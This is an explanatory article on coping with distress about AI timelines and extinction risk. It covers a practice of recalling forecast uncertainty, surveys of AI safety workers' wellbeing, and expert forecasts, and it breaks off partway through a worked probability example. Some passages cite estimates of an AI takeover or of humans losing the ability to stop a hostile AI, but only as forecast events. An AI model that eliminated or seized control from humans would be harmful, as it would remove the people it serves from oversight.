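# Coping with worry about AI timelines and extinction risk by recalling how uncertain they are

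## What the worry is about and how people respond to it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people who do this work believe that AI far more capable than humans may arrive within years and may kill everyone. Some find this belief very hard to live with. One way they cope is to recall how uncertain both the date and the outcome are, and then turn to work that they enjoy and have some reason to think is good.

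The evidence in this opening part comes from people's own accounts in forum posts, a podcast interview and a speech. These accounts can show that people respond in a certain way, and sometimes why, but not how many do or whether it makes them feel better than people who don't.

### A deadline and a verdict

Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Forecasters define it differently, so two people who name different years may be predicting different events. Their estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of ability are called AI timelines. A timeline is best stated as a spread of probabilities over dates (for example, a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035, and a 20% chance that it hasn't happened by 2050), though in conversation people usually give a single year. Forethought's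 *Broad Timelines* illustrates the range. The short end is a forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the long end, with a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

The other estimate is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is less precise than it looks because people define it differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. Some set a time limit, and some assume that AGI gets built. *varieties of doom* is by a writer who used to give 12% in private conversation while feeling that "doom" conflated several ideas.

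Estimates of when AGI will arrive are separate from estimates of whether it will cause a catastrophe, and someone can expect AGI in three years and think it will go well. The chance of catastrophe from AGI built by a given date is the chance that it is built by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is. Suppose a person puts 50% on AGI by 2035 and 20% on catastrophe if it is built, whatever the date. The chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and ends in catastrophe is then 10%, which is horrifying but far from certain.

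An AI timeline distresses people in the way a deadline does. It affects their decisions about pensions, training and children, and whether they feel they can justify a weekend off. One memoir on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good with their money and careers, is titled *no one in my org puts money in their pension*. The date is also uncertain, which may make planning harder than a fixed date would. A reader commenting under Ozy Brennan's post *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* said that if they knew they had only a few years to live, they would drop paid work that did nothing for the problems they cared about, but since they don't know, they still have to find a job.

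A high p(doom) gives people no date to plan around, and it threatens the point of having plans. The same reader took comfort from the idea that people would remember their work after they died, and extinction takes away that comfort. This worry often comes together with the worry about short timelines. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) compares the feeling to having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years left, where survival would be a surprise.

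Worry here means repeated and mostly verbal thinking about bad things that might happen, which is different from holding either estimate. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% may rarely think about it, while someone with a p(doom) of 1% may think of little else. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* describes its writer spending every free second searching the internet for the timelines and p(doom) of anyone who sounds credible. A way of coping may change how much time a person spends worrying without changing the odds they believe in.

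### The practice in three steps

The practice begins when a person notices that, in their dread, they are treating a probability as a certainty. They are thinking "we will all be dead by 2030", but if a friend asked them at a calm moment for a probability they would defend, they might say 15%. According to an actuarial table, Ozy can expect to live another 47 years. Ozy argues that being certain of only five would be worse than facing a 50% chance of missing the full 47.

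Next the person deliberately reminds themselves of what nobody currently knows about timelines or extinction. This uncertainty reminder might be, "I don't know when AGI will come, informed people disagree by decades, and I don't know that it will kill us." It should be accurate about uncertainty in both directions, since AGI may also come sooner than expected. If the person's considered estimate of the risk is 15% but they have come to feel certain of disaster, the reminder is meant to bring them back to 15%, not to zero.

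Then they find something to do that is plausibly good, meaning that they can give a reason to think it helps, even if they haven't shown that it is the best option. Preferably, it is also something they enjoy. *Dying with Whimsy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how people come to adopt this standard. They have ideas of their own, discover that others are already trying most of them, and feel hopeless. Finally, they see that some work "could plausibly be useful" and do it even though it feels marginal.

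Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems. Rodriguez (2026) told her guest that when she feels doomed, she reminds herself that outcomes have different probabilities and that she would be very surprised if there were absolutely no chance of success. She then divides the possible worlds into those where humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those where AI was never going to be a problem, and those where effort can change what happens. She acts as if she lives in one of the last group, "because that's all I can do, really", and lets herself feel sad about the worlds where nothing would have helped.

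There is a piece of reasoning inside this that is worth writing out. Call the probabilities of the three sets *a* (doomed regardless), *b* (safe regardless) and *c* (effort matters), so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. If a person's work raises the chance of a good outcome by some amount *d* in the worlds where effort matters, and by nothing elsewhere, then the expected gain from the work is *c* × *d*. Neither *a* nor *b* appears in the product. A pessimist with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 has exactly as much reason to work as an optimist with those two numbers swapped, since *c* is 0.3 for both. So Rodriguez's version does not need p(doom) to be low. It needs *c* to be above zero, and large enough for the work to be worth the trouble. (Real situations are messier, as effort can matter a little or a lot.)

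Her account differs from the three steps only in that she calls playing her part meaningful and does not say she enjoys it. Gretta Duleba, a former therapist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, comes closer on that point. In her Secular Solstice speech, *For Every Ailment*, she tells the audience that people may or may not find a way through, and that they will be glad of what they have built either way. She also gives them permission to build something unrelated to AI. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related case for keeping up an ordinary life, partly because a normal future could still happen and one would want to be ready for it.

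Rodriguez's guest, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, endorsed her reasoning and said that anyone certain of doom is overconfident. But earlier in the same 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a warning that bears on the second step. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, sometimes asks an anxious person to list the evidence for and against the feared thing. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who worry about extinction, because they have usually already reviewed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. The two remarks are compatible as long as the reminder only brings back a conclusion the person has already reached and doesn't restart the argument about the odds. Someone whose considered estimate of the risk is 95% has little uncertainty to recall.

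People outside the field have also tried this reminder, with mixed results. In a thread on the public question site MetaFilter, *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?* (2023), one person agreed that remembering the future is unknown helps prevent fear, but said they coped mainly by not thinking about the subject, using software to block Twitter and LessWrong.

This is a pattern in what people report, not a named therapy, and it has no manual or agreed way to tell whether someone is doing it properly. Parts of it resemble methods that clinicians use. The turn to enjoyable action, for example, looks much like behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people schedule activities they value and record how they feel. The resemblance is a reason to look at the clinical research, but it doesn't show that the results apply here, since most of those patients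 did not believe that the world might end.

### How coping became an open topic

People had feared extinction from AI for years before they publicly discussed how to live with the fear. That discussion began in April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published "MIRI announces new 'Death with Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. Writing partly in jest, around April Fools' Day, he argued that survival was so unlikely that people should aim for dignity instead. Within the same fortnight, several AI laboratories published impressive results. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2022) describes the calls to sound the alarm, proposals for coping psychologically, and decisions to change careers that followed. Ruby advised readers to work out their own expectations before panicking, and added in a footnote that there was no broad consensus on p(doom) and that Yudkowsky was merely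 the latest person to state his view.

That footnote is in effect an uncertainty reminder, and the comments under the post show that it does not comfort everyone. A layperson who had followed the field for a long time wrote of being in "the worst of both worlds". Much of the forum seemed to be telling them that they would die and should retrain in machine learning. They could not judge whether the forum was right, and not knowing was a large part of their distress.

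Others answered Yudkowsky with stances of their own, in posts that *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects and summarises ("alignment" is the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend). Jeffrey Ladish borrowed an idea from the card game Magic, in which a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays for those. The blogger TurnTrout argued that people who expect a terrible future do not have to be glum about it. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, so that even an awful outcome could not shake their core sense of self.

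Parts of the three-step practice appear throughout the collection. Justis argues that AI risk should perhaps not change most life plans, stressing how hard it is to predict the future and comparing a 2% chance of AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%). Scammell and DivineMango point out that this argument depends on near-term doom being fairly unlikely, below about 40%. Tsvi urges people not to give up intellectual play to do more alignment-related work, and Holden Karnofsky recommends robustly good actions over a rush to do something.

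The list's compilers say there is no right way to respond, but their ideal is wellbeing that would last even if the probability of solving alignment fell to zero. Recalling uncertainty can't provide that, because at zero there would be no uncertainty left to recall. The compilers also caution that conversations about doom can worsen existing mental health conditions, and that their list is no substitute for professional help. They updated it in April 2023, after a year of large advances in AI.

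By the summer of 2026 the subject had moved beyond the forums. Ozy had profiled calm believers in imminent superintelligence for *Asterisk* magazine, and a critic replied in *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* that such people are pretending to be afraid, since anyone really frightened would do something uncomfortable about it. The criticism has some force against the people in the profile, who talk of good whisky and hot showers. But successful coping would also make people calm, so calm alone can't show whether someone believes in the danger. Rodriguez and Greenberg recorded their interview that June, drawing on conversations with therapists and a small survey by Greenberg's team. 80,000 Hours announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 July as *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*.

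The wider public was hearing far more about the danger by then. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 63* (2026), sent on 19 March, said that catastrophic stories about AI had been flooding the media. On 19 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a wave of viral videos warning about AI and said that AI safety groups were moving to sign up content creators. It also reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity.

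### What a person using the practice has to answer

Anyone who tries or judges this practice has several questions to answer. Is the reminder accurate, or has "nobody knows" become "it will probably be fine"? Does the person say it once and get on with the day, or do they need to repeat it and recheck the forecasts within the hour? They should be able to say why the work they turn to might help, or admit it if they simply like the work. Some decisions, such as whether to have a child or pay into a pension, must be made while the date is still uncertain, and remembering that uncertainty doesn't settle them. What should someone do who has thought it through carefully and still believes that catastrophe is likely? And how would anyone know that the practice made them feel better, when a bad month might have passed by itself?

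## How common distress is among AI safety workers, and what kinds there are

Recalling that AI forecasts are uncertain corrects the mistake of treating them as settled. Someone who lies awake because their contract ends in March, or who feels guilty about taking Sunday off, isn't making that mistake. So it helps to know what the distress is about before trying this approach.

The evidence is limited to a few opt-in surveys and to accounts by therapists, coaches and people in the field. Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of AI safety workers, which would be hard without a full list of them.

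### The Clearer Thinking survey

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, which advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Greenberg described the results in his 80,000 Hours interview. Each question received between about 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. They picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six.

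| Challenge | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death (one's own or other people's) | 22% |

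Just over half (52%) said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder (excessive, hard-to-control worry that lasts for months and impairs a person's life). Rodriguez was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a good deal without having either disorder, which is plausible, since someone can feel like a fraud at work for years without being ill.

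Little in the table is clearly about the forecast. Fear of death comes closest, but only about 9% of people mentioned it when describing their challenges in their own words. "Anxiety or worry" could refer to extinction or to something else, such as a performance review. On these figures, reminding people that the forecast is uncertain addresses a complaint that most respondents didn't have, or at least didn't single out.

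That conclusion may not hold for AI safety workers, because the survey wasn't limited to them. Clearer Thinking invited people who worked, or had once worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, or biological and nuclear safety. Some of these causes, such as animal welfare, give the people working on them no special reason to fear death. If half the respondents worked on causes like that and none of them picked fear of death, the rate among the other half would be 44%, twice the published figure. Greenberg gave no breakdown by cause, so the real rate among AI safety workers could be well above 22% or no different. People have still cited the survey as evidence about AI safety workers, assuming that these workers resemble the other respondents.

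The survey's invitation said that it was about psychological challenges, so people who had experienced some were more likely to respond. Even a random sample of 80 would leave each percentage uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction, so the order of the top five means little. In a larger survey of effective altruists in 2022, most respondents said that their involvement in the movement had been neutral or good for their mental health. But people whom the movement had made miserable may have left before the survey. The first survey probably overstates distress and the second probably understates it, and neither gives a rate that one could safely apply to AI safety.

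Greenberg's team also asked what had helped most. For each remedy, they calculated the share of people who had tried it who named it as most helpful. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family about the issues stood out, though Greenberg gave no percentages. This is fairer than counting everybody's answers, since many people will never have tried medication. But it can't show that a remedy caused the improvement, because people tend to start therapy when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better a few months later without it.

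The team asked respondents what they would tell someone like them who was about to enter the field. Many advised working at a sustainable pace, having friends outside the community, and acting on early warning signs such as bad sleep instead of waiting for a collapse.

Greenberg reported nothing about people recalling uncertainty, so his survey is no evidence for or against that step. It offers a little support for the next step, turning to work. Some respondents said their anxiety went down once they began doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. But these people had found something to do, and those who looked and failed may feel quite differently.

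### A survey of AI safety people alone

A smaller survey from Australia and New Zealand covered only AI safety. Its organiser first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, then turned the obstacles they described into a questionnaire. Of the 37 respondents, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, 14 said often or always, 12 said sometimes and three said never. About 83% of respondents had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

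In this group, 39% were often or always lonely, not far from the 32% who picked loneliness in Greenberg's survey. I don't expect either figure to hold everywhere, since people in Australia and New Zealand live far from AI safety's main centres, and more than half of this group were still trying to enter the field. The organiser, who has no training in social science, warned that there would be errors.

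Respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs and the lack of mentorship as their biggest obstacles, with averages of 3.11 and 3.03 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The questionnaire had no question about fear of extinction, so its results can't be used to compare that fear with these obstacles. But facts about AI timelines won't stop someone from feeling like a failure after repeated rejections.

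Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) may provide better numbers. It is open to any adult who engages with effective altruism, including people who are thriving, and includes questions about diagnoses. Rethink Wellbeing promised to publish the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, but none seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The results will cover effective altruists in general, so they can't settle much about AI safety workers without a separate breakdown for that group.

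### Is it the threat or the job?

People in the field disagree about why so many of them are struggling. Some think it's because they spend their days thinking about everyone dying. Others think it's because AI safety is a high-pressure profession full of ambitious young people, with long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status, which would make people unhappy whatever they worked on. They point to early-career academia, where distress is also common but isn't blamed on fear of extinction.

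Distress is also common among academics. When the journal *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) in 2020, 51% said they had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. That is similar to the 45% in Greenberg's survey, though his question also counted people who had only considered cutting back, and didn't cover the same reasons. In a 2021 meta-analysis of studies of PhD students, an estimated 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had those of anxiety.

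The 54% who reported anxiety or worry to Greenberg's team can't be compared directly with that 17% to show that working on global problems is three times as bad, because picking "anxiety or worry" from a list takes much less distress than reporting clinically significant symptoms. Greenberg's questions about disorders are a closer match, and he found very few cases. If "very few" means well below 17%, his respondents may have had better clinical mental health than the average PhD student, but one can't say more without the number.

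Defenders of the first explanation reply that academia is a special case because it has poor pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in a well-funded field are as distressed as postdocs, they argue, something else must be distressing them, and the threat of extinction is the natural candidate.

Many AI safety jobs are insecure, which weakens this reply. One estimate, probably an undercount, put full-time staff at self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025. People who run training programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships for 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, whereas postdoc contracts tend to run for a year or more. One person can also do several fellowships, so the two numbers measure different things, but they still suggest that a great many people in the field are between temporary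 positions. MATS, a well-known research fellowship, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4% to 7% more recently.

The threat could still be harming AI safety workers despite the resemblance to academia, and their jobs could be too, despite the money in the field. A better test would compare people with similar jobs but different forecasts, which no published survey has done. If the threat causes the distress, researchers with a high p(doom) should be more distressed than those with equally secure posts and a low one. If the job causes it, distress should depend on contracts and hours, and a researcher with permanent funding and a p(doom) of 50% should be doing fairly well.

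The two causes can also work together, which I suspect is common.

Someone who believes there are three years left has a reason to cancel a holiday that a botany postdoc doesn't. That belief leads to long hours, which lead to burnout. One programme manager in the field has suggested that people there burn out even without working the longest hours, because with stakes this high they can always find another reason to keep going. A more accurate forecast might relieve some of the pressure on someone who overworks for this reason, but it wouldn't help a colleague who works late because their grant is about to run out.

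### Which kinds of distress a reminder could help

The therapists Rodriguez consulted before the 80,000 Hours interview described a rough sequence. Some people feel a high when they first take these risks seriously, because they have learned something important and have a part to play. A constant low-grade state of emergency follows. Over time this can turn into burnout, and some people lose hope as they learn how hard the problem is. A reminder that suits someone at one stage may be useless to them two years later.

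Recalling how uncertain timelines are is most likely to help with worry about the forecast itself, at least in people who have come to feel certain of doom. But one psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes a client, Bella (a disguised case, like all of the therapist's examples), for whom this reminder could backfire. Bella is anxious because she doesn't know whether AGI is one year away or five, or whether anyone would notice in time if AI suddenly became far more capable. Telling her that nobody knows would only repeat what frightens her. Her previous therapist also made things worse by treating the fear as irrational.

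Another of the cases, Francesca, is a computer scientist who finds the arguments for extinction risk convincing but sees that many leading researchers regard people like her as cranks. She already knows that experts disagree, but she lacks a way to hold her own view while others scoff at it. A reminder of the uncertainty helps her only if it lets her stop trying to settle the matter every day.

Recalling how uncertain timelines are may help more than expected with loss of meaning. Alex, an engineer in the same set of cases, worked at a company trying to slow ageing. He came to believe that AGI would either kill everyone or end ageing, so he quit, and began to wonder whether to invest, exercise or floss his teeth. His reasoning depends on AGI arriving soon and having one of only two outcomes. If there is a fair chance that AGI takes another 25 years, research on ageing could help a lot of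 people in the meantime, and he will still need healthy teeth. The therapist's advice, to rediscover meaning in a world that doesn't supply it, is a larger task. If nothing seems worth doing because a person is depressed, correcting the forecast may not help. Greenberg thinks depressed people usually don't need to solve the existential problem first, and can begin to recover by doing things again.

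Grief is harder to ease by recalling uncertainty, because people can grieve over something that may not happen. One parent in the effective altruism community has written about the possibility that their son will not live to adulthood. The parent had recently been hit hard by the news that a friend's spouse had an illness with a 1% chance of being fatal, and was not confident that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was as good as 99%. Someone who grieves over a 1% risk will not stop because the true risk from AI might be 10% instead of 30%.

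The writer found one thought about probabilities "surprisingly reassuring". A friend had pointed out that AI will lengthen the boy's life in expectation, because he might live much longer if it goes well. The arithmetic is correct but slightly misleading. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that he has a 20% chance of dying at 10 and an 80% chance of living to 120. His average lifespan is then 98 years, well above the 80 or so he might otherwise expect, but he still has a one in five chance of dying as a child. The average is a reason for hope, but it can't take away the grief about the other possibility, and a parent who relies on it too heavily may feel tricked.

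Another parent, who lectures on global catastrophes, replied that they think about the same thing every day without being much bothered. Their two-year-old spent his first days in intensive care, when his odds of survival were worse than they are now, and they believe he will more likely than not reach old age. They also do what they can about the risks and take comfort in how many others do too. This is nearly the whole practice, and it seems to work for them. But they say they had largely stopped worrying about things years earlier, so they may have been calm before they began thinking this way.

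Guilt about not working enough barely depends on the forecast. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that, because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Cutting p(doom) from 50% to 5% doesn't change that, because a 5% chance of everyone dying still leaves more work than one person could ever do. Recalling that the forecast is uncertain might even make the guilt worse, since a person who felt sure of doom could at least tell themselves that an extra hour would make no difference. It might help instead to remember how uncertain the effect of that hour is. Rodriguez has noticed that her own guilt comes partly from feeling special, as if she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. She thinks it's more accurate to say that she has a part to play, though not an enormous one, and that a few more hours this week won't decide how things turn out.

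People who feel isolated need others to talk to, but a coach who works with people in AI safety (and who admits to a professional interest in the subject) reports that many can't explain to anyone outside the field how their work feels. The conversation either becomes a twenty-minute lecture on alignment or jumps to reassurance that somebody must have this under control. So a person who finds comfort in telling themselves that "nobody really knows" can still feel brushed off when a friend says it. Greenberg suggests talking about the feeling rather than the facts, since a sister who thinks that AI risk is nonsense can still sympathise with someone whose job is upsetting. Rodriguez doubted that this would work on all of her friends and family, some of whom would just think that she was "kind of insane".

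Remembering uncertainty may help relationships between colleagues, though. The therapists told her that some clients had drifted away from close friends over questions such as whether it is acceptable to work at a leading AI company. Disagreements about whether superintelligence is two or twenty years away can also strain a friendship, and it is easier to stay friends when people remember that the other person may be right.

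A reminder that AI timelines are uncertain is most likely to come too late for people with burnout. Dmitry, a student in one of the psychotherapist's cases, thought about AI safety or worked on it all the time. When he burned out, he didn't understand what had happened, and he became depressed because he could no longer work. A respondent to Greenberg's survey described swinging between frantic effort and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Earlier on, a broader view of timelines might have persuaded either of them to plan for a career of decades instead of a sprint. An exhausted person needs rest and probably a change in how they work, which a reminder about uncertainty can't provide.

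## Writing down what is uncertain about timelines and extinction risk

Someone whose distress does come from the forecast needs a reminder that is true, and it is hard to compose a true sentence about probabilities while frightened. It is easier to write one at a calm moment and keep it. This takes five steps:

1. Write down the dreaded sentence, with its date.
2. Split it into two claims: that AGI will exist by that date, and that it will cause a catastrophe if it does.
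3. Give each claim a range of probabilities.
4. Note what each range depends on.
5. Write one sentence that is both true and specific.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this exercise makes people feel better. The evidence in this section is forecasts and surveys of forecasters, which can make a reminder accurate but can't show that it helps. Some of the newest forecasts are more frightening than those from earlier in 2026, so anyone who does the exercise honestly may end up with higher numbers than they had in the spring.

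### Choosing a sentence that can have a probability

"AI is going to kill us soon" is too vague to have a probability. "We will all be dead by 2030" is better, but it combines several events. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists events that people's timelines may refer to, including the development of AI with a particular ability, the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. A frightened person can easily treat a date for the first of these as a date for the last.

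Humans might still be able to stop a hostile AI long after AGI arrives. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long after AGI humans would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this happens within three years, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. If he is right and AGI arrives in 2030, there is an even chance that people could still plausibly stop such an AI in 2040.

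Others worry that there may be far less time. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Neither is quite a prediction that everyone will be dead next year. An OpenAI employee complained in reply to Lifland that some people use phrases like his to mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

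The example here is therefore "We will all be dead because of AI built by 2030", where the date refers to when the AI is built, as it does in most forecasts. The second claim must then be about AGI that arrives by 2030, since AGI that arrives in 2060 might be safer. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters in 2026, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

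### When AGI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the shortest timelines among detailed forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

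These forecasters now predict much earlier dates than they did before, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

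Five days after METR published this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

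Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, especially to Lifland's later dates, and seems to have been writing before those dates changed. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the first general AI system was October 2032. Unlike the other milestones here, that question includes a robotics test.

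The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave 2047.

| Source | What has to happen | Date or probability | Condition |
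|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including a robotics test | October 2032 | |
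| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | No nuclear war or similar disaster, and no international pause |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 |

These dates answer different questions. The institute's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could replace its researchers with AI in 2027 and still not have AI that meets this standard. The median expert's date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it would then arrive by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This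 estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

The definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, because these groups also disagree about timing. AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 would meet much of the institute's standard, and the median expert gave only a 25% chance of reaching that standard by 2039, even assuming it happens this century.

It would be a mistake to pick the panel's date because it is the most comforting. The experts answered before METR's report and may have changed their minds. They also seem to have underestimated near-term progress. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

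Some recent evidence also points to longer timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* would imply. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released as much detail, while METR studied only Anthropic. Progress may be speeding up more at one company than at the others, or the two methods may measure different things.

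A single year also hides how wide each forecaster's range is. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence had a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's had a range of 2028 to 2165. Although both men were known for short timelines, each left a 10% chance that it would take well over a century. Their November ranges are presumably narrower, but a single year would still hide the spread. The AI Futures Project has noted that such forecasts are skewed, with a long tail of late dates that a median doesn't show.

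### What counts as a catastrophe

The newest expert figures on risk are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one under each of two scenarios for progress by 2030, slow and rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

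| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid row applies to the example sentence because that row assumes very capable AI exists by 2030. It also shows why the date should refer to the AI's arrival rather than to a catastrophe. Even with progress that fast, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at a tenth of the chance by 2100.

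Most people could survive a catastrophe in this sense, so a 10% chance of one is not a 10% chance that everyone dies. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that his team had earlier asked about extinction separately. The definition also leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control but kills few people. Someone who dreads that future as much as death should count it, which will make their estimate higher.

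Alexander's estimates show how much the definition of p(doom) can matter. His p(doom), the chance that AI eliminates humanity, is 20%. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a brutal dictatorship. Counting those outcomes too would add 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%) and raise his p(doom) to 44%.

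Experts and superforecasters have disagreed about this risk for years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance, and the median domain expert gave it 12%. The drop from that 12% to the 10% from 2026 doesn't show that experts have grown calmer, because the newer figure comes from a different panel and assumes rapid progress. For extinction alone, the middle 90% of the 2022 forecasters' estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

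The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse so deep that, for example, the population stayed below a million for a million years. One critic thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI, because an AI takeover needn't shrink the economy or the population that far.

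Some of these numbers may depend on how the question is asked, even for the same person. A 2025 forum post about a major flaw in how the Forecasting Research Institute presented its results mentions an earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds of "1 in X". Anyone writing down their own estimate can check it by expressing it both ways. Someone who finds 5% right but 1 in 20 absurd doesn't yet have an estimate, since the two are the same probability.

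### Working out the example

Suppose someone is unsure whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60%, 25% or 5%, and gives these estimates weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They are also unsure whether the extinction risk, if AGI does arrive by then, is 10%, 40% or 80%, and they use the same weights in the same order. All these numbers are invented.

AGI by 2030: (0.5 × 60%) + (0.3 × 25%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 38.5%

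Catastrophe if it arrives: (0.5 × 10%) + (0.3 × 40%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 33%

Both: 38.5% × 33% = about 13%

The last line treats the two sets of views as independent, so that learning which timeline is right would reveal nothing about the risk. This is probably wrong. A person who expects a very fast takeoff has reasons to think that AGI will come soon and also that nobody will be ready for it. If the highest risk views go with the shortest timelines as far as the weights allow, the sum looks like this:

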